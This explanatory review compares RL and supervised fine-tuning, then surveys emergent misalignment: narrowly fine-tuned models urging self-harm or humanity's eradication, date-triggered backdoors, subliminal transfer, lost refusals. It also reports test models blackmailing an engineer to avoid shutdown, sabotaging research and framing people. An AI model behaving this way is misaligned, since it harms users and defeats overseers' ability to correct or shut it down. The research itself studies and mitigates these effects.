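RL's clearest lead was on the non-reasoning tasks, where TI_non was +29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT. Answer format may explain some of that gap. The SFT model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of telling factual statements from invented ones. Guessing would score far higher, so most of the model's answers were probably in a format the scoring program couldn't use.

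The two training runs differed in more than the method. SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL's. It trained on one answer per problem for one and a half passes over the data, while RL sampled 16 rollouts each time a problem came up, about 1.1 million in all. Ren and colleagues later trained the same base model for eight passes, and its instruction following fell early on but then recovered.

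Huan and colleagues also surveyed existing models. All nine SFT models had a negative TI_non, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, and all the RL models started from base models. A base model can improve on non-reasoning tasks just by learning to answer questions, whereas an instruction-tuned model can already do this, so its scores have further to fall. One pair in the survey avoids this problem because both versions of General-Reasoner started from the Qwen3 14B base model. TI_non was −56.6 for the SFT version and +38.9 for the RL version.

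### Does RL stay closer to the base model?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why RL might do less damage. They argue that a new task usually has many good solutions, and that RL tends to reach one close to the model it started from. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

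with the sum over all answers y. They average this over prompts from the new task, so nobody needs data from the old ones. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Swapping π₀ and π gives a different quantity, the reverse KL.

In one of their experiments, a small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, both "4" and "8" are correct. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation treats all odd digits as one answer.

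| Model | "4" (%) | "8" (%) | An odd digit (%) | KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the base model's proportions | 82.5 | 16.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Learned to say "8" | 1 | 98 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Both trained models are 99% accurate. RL leads towards the first, because the model samples "4" five times as often as "8" and gets the same reward for each. SFT leads to the second if the labels happen to be "8". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the perfectly accurate solution with the lowest reverse KL. They extend this to RL by assuming, among other things, that the set of distributions the model can represent is convex, which may not be true of real neural networks.

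They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. RL left the old abilities nearly intact, while SFT could reach similar results on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting. Because they tried many settings, a badly chosen learning rate is less likely to explain the difference. The RL runs had no penalty for moving away from the base model. Neither did those of Huan and colleagues, who also found a lower KL divergence from the base model after RL. On instruction-following prompts, their RL model's divergence was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the SFT model trained without long reasoning.

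Several further tests support the account:

- In the digit task, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, including one that gives more importance to weights the old task depends on.
- When the researchers chose the SFT labels to keep the KL as low as possible, SFT forgot even less than RL.
- SFT on answers from an RL-trained model preserved old abilities as well as RL did.
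- A version of RL that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. Sampling from the model itself therefore seems to matter more than learning from mistakes.

The evidence is weaker for language models, where KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the digit task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends KL on the new data as a way to estimate forgetting, but quotes only the digit-task figure. The theory also concerns the reverse KL, while the best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π). This mismatch is minor, since the reverse KL did almost as well in the digit task, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

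A more important limit is that these experiments measure forgetting, not the transfer of a new skill. An unchanged copy of the base model has a KL of zero and forgets nothing, but it has no new skill to transfer. A low KL can therefore explain why RL on mathematics leaves instruction following intact, but not why the same training would improve performance on science questions.

### Making SFT more like RL

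If the size of the SFT update is the problem, a different loss might help. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled the answers itself:

∇L_SFT = −E[(1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π(· | x)

The term 1[y = y*] is 1 if the sample matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT then looks like RL with a reward for exact copies, except that it divides the reward by the answer's probability. Wu and colleagues blame this division for unstable training and poor generalization. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability p_t:

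L_DFT = −E[Σ sg(p_t) · log p_t]

Here p_t is the probability of the reference answer's token t given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and sg means that training treats the factor as a constant.

A token's logit is the raw score that the model turns into the token's probability, p. SFT pushes up the reference token's logit with a strength of 1 − p, and DFT with a strength of p(1 − p).

| Probability of the reference token | Push with SFT | Push with DFT |
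|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In SFT, the gradient with respect to each logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Dividing by a tiny probability gives an improbable answer a large weight, but the model would rarely sample that answer, which offsets the weight. DFT differs from SFT in that the model learns almost nothing from tokens it finds very improbable. This keeps it closer to what it would have written anyway, as in RL.

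Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems from NuminaMath. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 21.3% before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after DFT. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with SFT and to 11.0% with DFT. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

These gains are large, but the tests cover the same subject as the training data, so they are weak evidence about transfer to other tasks. The choice of data may also have favoured DFT. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on NuminaMath's solutions lowered Qwen3 14B's scores, and a loss that gives less weight to improbable tokens should help most when the reference answers are a poor fit for the model. But the same weighting should make it harder for the model to learn something to which it assigns low probability,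 such as a new fact.

### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL does better simply because it trains on more and better-suited answers. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve general reasoning benchmarks in subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics. RL sampled eight rollouts per problem. The SFT answers came from either Qwen3 14B, a stronger model, or the "RL-tuned" model, Qwen2.5 7B after the RL run.

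They first gave SFT one correct answer per problem. They then matched the data to the RL run in three steps:

1. **Solvable problems.** They kept one correct answer for each of the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. General reasoning improved even though the dataset got smaller.
2. **Correct rollouts.** They included as many correct answers to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,600 in total. This brought SFT to slightly below RL.
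3. **All rollouts.** They added about 98,600 wrong answers to match the total number of rollouts, about 138,000. SFT then did as well as RL.

| Training | Answers | General reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.8 |
| RL | 8 rollouts per problem | 43.8 |
| SFT, Qwen3 14B | 1 per problem | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-tuned model | 1 per problem | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-tuned and 30% Qwen3 14B | 1 per problem | 40.1 |
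| SFT, Qwen3 14B | 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL-tuned model | 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-tuned and 10% Qwen3 14B | 138,000 | 44.4 |

The benefit of dropping unsolved problems fits the GRPO formula, since a problem the model never solves has no effect on RL either. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a related argument about models that handle images and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap. Hou and colleagues summarize its explanation as RL implicitly selecting problems of medium difficulty.

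Wrong answers help, which is surprising because SFT trains the model to imitate them and they make up 71% of the largest dataset. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade 10,000 wrong answers from each source. The graders rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4%. The model seems to learn from the reasoning even when the final result is wrong.

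Using more answers also means more training, so Hou and colleagues repeated the smaller datasets until the compute was about equal. General reasoning got worse as the number of different answers fell. This seems compatible with Ren and colleagues' finding that repeating 2,500 examples beat a single pass through 20,000, because the two studies varied different things. Ren and colleagues varied the number of problems, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the problems the same and varied the number of solutions to each. Even Hou and colleagues' full dataset repeated each problem about eight times, with a different solution each time.

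Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include rare solution methods. The researchers used a language model to sort the methods into 138 kinds, such as parity arguments and generating functions, then removed answers that used the rarer ones and trained again. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers, while the comparison model used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. Removing those answers clearly changed the model's behavior, but the counts don't show how much rare methods raise accuracy. The comparison model had more correct uses mostly because it succeeded more often when it used rare methods, and that could have other causes.

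They also prove, for a one-layer transformer, that RL learns all valid methods equally while SFT learns only those common enough in its data. They analyze a single training step that starts with a fixed output layer, so the proof illustrates the idea more than it explains the experiments.

The evidence that SFT outperformed RL is weak. The 90/10 mix led by 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, and that error accounts only for the choice of test questions. Hou and colleagues also tried several mixes and trained each one only once. On a second base model, Qwen3 8B, the 90/10 mix scored 41.3%, RL scored 42.5%, and the best mix, 50/50, scored 42.6%. It is safer to read both experiments as ties.

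### Near-zero scores on MMLU-Pro

Some of the SFT models in this study scored implausibly low on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The table shows the models trained on one answer per problem. MMLU-Pro+ is a variant of MMLU-Pro.

| Training | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU-Pro+ (%) | Average of all 12 tests (%) | Average without these two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 21.0 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
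| RL | 45.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3 14B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-tuned model | 19.4 | 13.8 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mix | 21.3 | 15.1 | 40.1 | 44.5 |

Random guessing would score about 10% on MMLU-Pro, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the model's score of 1.1%. The same model got 75.0% on MATH500 and 27.3% on difficult science questions. The scoring program probably failed to find a valid choice in most of the model's MMLU-Pro answers. The training prompts asked for the final answer in a box, and the model may have kept using that format when the test expected a different one. It may also have written such long answers that the test cut them off.

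Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3 14B's answers shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the 70/30 mix almost disappears. Dropping the tests may overcorrect, because some of RL's advantage on them could be real. But a comparison about reasoning in general shouldn't hinge on two closely related benchmarks.

Format may also explain part of what SFT gained from training on more answers. When SFT used the RL-tuned model's answers, its average score rose 5.0 points, from 38.7% in the smallest comparison to 43.7% in the largest. Raising the two MMLU-Pro scores to RL's level would alone have added 3.7 points.

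The same doubt applies to RL's ten-point gain over the base model. About 88% of that gain comes from four of the twelve tests: the two MMLU-Pro sets, ACPBench and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The base model scored only 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard and below chance on MMLU-Pro. On the other eight tests, RL gained an average of 1.7 points. Every model received its questions in a chat format, which a base model may handle badly, so part of the gain could come from RL teaching the model to answer in a usable form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model practice with the answer format before testing, which would help separate this effect from better reasoning.

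Even if format explains most of the gap, RL still has a practical advantage. The RL model was also trained on prompts that asked for a boxed answer, yet it could still answer MMLU-Pro in a form that the grading program accepted. This fits the evidence that RL disturbs old abilities less, but it doesn't show that RL teaches reasoning that transfers better.

### What remains when the data are equal

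SFT on the RL-tuned model's answers generalized as well as RL when both used the same number of rollouts and about the same training compute. This is strong evidence against the idea that imitation can only produce memorization. It doesn't show that SFT can replace RL, because the RL run had to come first, and generating the answers and training on them took more compute on top of that. The result is most useful to a developer who already has an RL-trained model and wants to transfer its abilities to another model.

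When the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) answers came from Qwen3 14B, RL still scored higher even with the rollouts matched. On Qwen2.5 7B, RL scored 43.8% and SFT 36.7%; on Qwen3 8B, RL scored 42.5% and SFT 39.7%. Format failures may explain some of the gap. The rest would fit Harada and colleagues' finding that models benefit more from text to which they already assign high probability. But closeness to the base model can't fully explain transfer, because with one answer per problem, replacing 30% of the RL-tuned model's answers with Qwen3 14B's raised the average score slightly.

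The rollout-matching study still used different learning rates, 1e-6 for RL and 1e-5 for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues varied such settings widely and still found that RL forgot less, so the evidence that RL improves retention is stronger than the evidence that it improves transfer. In their experiments, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full RL, which suggests that the advantage comes from learning from the model's own answers. This procedure is SFT on answers that the model keeps regenerating as it improves. A direct test of transfer would compare it with GRPO and with SFT on a fixed set of the base model's own answers, using the same problems and number of rollouts, several seeds, and scoring that accepts any clear answer.

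## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task?

A fine-tuned model can keep its benchmark scores and still behave differently outside its training data. Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, so they don't show whether the model has become more likely to lie, flatter the user or help with a crime. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B on thirteen datasets of bad answers, such as insecure code and wrong financial advice. On average, the copies lost only 1.7 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, but they gave many more deceptive, discriminatory and dangerous answers to questions outside the subject of their training.

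### The discovery of emergent misalignment

In 2025, as Domingues and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Its responses included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick money, and calls to eradicate humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

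They had another language model judge the answers, using the alignment and coherence thresholds that Askin and colleagues reused. Most later studies kept this method, usually with the same eight questions or an extended set of 56.

The effect differs from a jailbreak, which makes a model stop refusing. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. It also describes replications with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A single rank-1 LoRA update was enough to cause the effect.

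### Why narrow training has broad effects

One explanation is that the model already has a representation of a malicious character from pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders to break that activity into features that people can often interpret. Several of the features that changed looked like "misaligned personas", and a toxic one had the strongest influence. Amplifying that feature made a model more misaligned and suppressing it made the model less so, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation.

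This doesn't explain why training changes the model's general character when it could just teach the model to write bad code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) found a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty to the training loss. But the general solution had a lower loss and held up better when perturbed, so ordinary training tends to reach it first.

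*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the persona account. It measured how far each test question lay from the centre of the training data in the base model's internal representation. The closer a question was to that centre, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper also found no single direction of misalignment that transferred between models.

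The distance result is compatible with a persona, since a malicious character could appear more readily on questions similar to the training data. The lack of a common direction is harder to reconcile with one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Both studies suggest that misalignment spreads unevenly and is partly predictable, but predicting where it appears doesn't explain what has changed in the model.

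Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning simply wears away earlier safety training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data. 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% did after training on toilet humour and similar themes. Losing safety training may therefore explain some low rates of misalignment in other studies. It can't explain all emergent misalignment, because Wang et al. also saw it in models that had never had safety training.

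It took only a few hundred harmless examples to restore alignment in Wang et al.'s experiments. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment depends more on the task than on the subject, but training on good answers from almost any combination of the two brought it close to zero.

### Weird generalization

Fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behaviour broadly even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola et al., 2025) describes emergent misalignment as one case of "weird generalization", in which a model extends a behaviour learned from very narrow data far beyond that data. For example, training on outdated names for birds can make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Presumably the model learns the period the names come from as well as the names themselves.

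Some of these changes appear only under certain conditions. In another of their experiments, a model learned benevolent goals in training but adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first *Terminator* film when the prompt gave the year as 1984. Testing the model without that date would not have revealed the change.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for such datasets. Each had to read like ordinary fine-tuning data but produce a chosen behaviour that would surprise a person who had inspected the data. The search found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, and many had the same effect on models of other families and sizes. Leading language models predicted the side effects better than people did, though the comparison may overstate their advantage because the search favoured datasets whose effects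 people wouldn't expect. The collection still shows that reading the training data is a poor safeguard against side effects.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a side effect from the teacher model that wrote its training data. Askin and colleagues describe a student that came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a teacher that preferred owls. They found that misalignment can spread from teacher to student even when the student writes all the training answers and the teacher only supplies a probability for each token. Filtering the teacher's text can't prevent this, because the student never trains on text the teacher wrote.

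*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) relays the objection that training on narrow data alone, as in much of this research, is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Developers who mix in ordinary data may see weaker side effects.

### How test questions change the measured rate

If misalignment is strongest on questions similar to the training data, the measured rate depends on which questions a researcher asks. Suppose a model trained on bad medical advice gives misaligned answers to 40% of questions about health and 5% of questions about history. A test with eight health questions and two history questions would give a rate of 33%. Reversing the mix would give 12%.

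Domingues and colleagues therefore removed test items on the subject of the fine-tuning data. They used 3,202 items in all, covering eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always shows the behaviour after fine-tuning. The formula gives more weight to increases in behaviours that were already common. A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% counts as 0.2. Deception increased most consistently, but its rate was already between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, so the formula magnifies its shift.

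These are the averages over the thirteen datasets. The last three columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift (Δ) | Deception (Δ) | Capability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
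| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Both Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after fine-tuning yet became more misaligned, which supports treating misalignment as distinct from a loss of refusals. Ministral's large shift is harder to interpret, because the model also lost capability and some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, perhaps because LoRA adapted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

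Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between the shift and model size, but Owain Evans, a co-author of the original study, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that stronger models are more vulnerable. Their results don't refute his claim, because size is only a rough guide to strength and they trained each model only once per dataset.

For twelve of the thirteen datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the shifts can't be due to the prompts or to fine-tuning itself.

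They then gave the usual eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The rate of misaligned answers correlated at 0.84 with the average shift, so this short test is a reasonable guide to the overall amount of change. It was much worse at showing what had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The short test also missed the effect of the insecure-code data behind the original discovery. Averaged over the eight base models, the models fine-tuned on that data scored 0.00 on the eight questions but had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

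The measured rate also depends on how the answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In *We Need a Better Way to Evaluate Emergent Misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on several real, harmless datasets and still measured emergent misalignment with the usual method. After reading the answers, they concluded that the method had counted several kinds of response that weren't emergent misalignment.

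### Refusals lost after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a small model for customer support may make it less safe even when the training data contains no harmful answers. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. On average, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the requests before fine-tuning and below 10% afterwards.

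The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal data. Models trained on those messages also leaked identifying details, sometimes in reply to philosophical questions. More than a tenth of their answers to the SORRY-Bench requests were harmful and also contained such a leak. Swapping the two speakers' roles in training reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusals.

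Removing personal data before training is sensible, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because refusals also fell when the training data contained none. The drop may not be specific to the booking data, since other harmless data can also weaken refusals. For example, training on long mathematical reasoning made Qwen3 14B comply with far more harmful requests. A support model trained on few requests that call for refusal may learn to help with any request. Comparing it with a model trained for equally long on unrelated harmless chats, including some refusals, would test this.

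### Teaching good behaviour that carries over

Developers also want some behaviour to spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to achieve this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An earlier test had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, for example by reading and answering a company's emails. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

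Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools for taking actions. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore relied on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters in dramatic stories. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the harmful action in three kinds of dilemma (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

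| Added training data | Tokens (millions) | Harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasons | about 30 | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

Training on tens of millions of tokens of good behaviour in almost the same situation had surprisingly little effect. Including the reasons for that behaviour in the training answers helped much more. To get those reasons, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions about ethics, then deleted the instructions before training.

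The advice data differ more from the test, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. But they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test, and they gave the best overall result in a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misalignment in such audits. Such training is risky because it removes the bad test results that would reveal the misalignment, while most of the misalignment remains.

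In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely lower than with no added data, so the advice data's distance from the test can't be what made it effective. The quality of the answers matters at least as much as the kind of situation, and the comparison with the dilemma data doesn't hold that quality constant.

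Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts weren't about blackmail and looked nothing like the test. The improvement lasted through later RL. A rate of 19% is still high, and the researchers regard such texts as a supplement to good RL training.

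In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many versions of their data. Some versions generalized, but others, including the most direct method, did not.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* suggests that this might happen because a language model contains several ways of behaving, each tied to cues in the prompt. Training could then change which one appears in a familiar setting without altering the others. A model that had learned to behave well in chats could keep its old behaviour for situations with tools. This would also explain why Kutasov and colleagues got a small improvement by adding tool descriptions to their chat training, even though the model never needed the tools.

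### What to include in a test of unintended change

A developer should give the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and to a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. When the training data are harmless, as with customer support, the control should instead be trained on the same amount of different harmless data. Each comparison needs several training runs, for the same reasons as with accuracy.

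The questions should range from close to the training data to far from it, with results reported separately for each distance. They should include open-ended questions, direct requests for harmful help, and situations in which the model can act. Some prompts should also repeat incidental features of the training data, such as its format or a date, because a model whose behavior has changed may look normal without them.

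Refusals, coherence, capability and each kind of misconduct need separate scores. A person should read a sample of both the answers the judge flags and those it passes.

Small test sets are inadequate for rates as low as these. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ as reliably as in the earlier formula for the number of training runs, each model has to give about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

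independent answers. For a rise from 5% to 10%, that is roughly 580. Asking eight questions 73 times each wouldn't be enough, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, since no misaligned answers in 400 independent attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.75%.

If the developer then changes the training data to fix a problem, the questions that revealed it are no longer a fair test. To check whether the fix generalizes, the developer needs a separate set of questions that nobody has used to choose the data.
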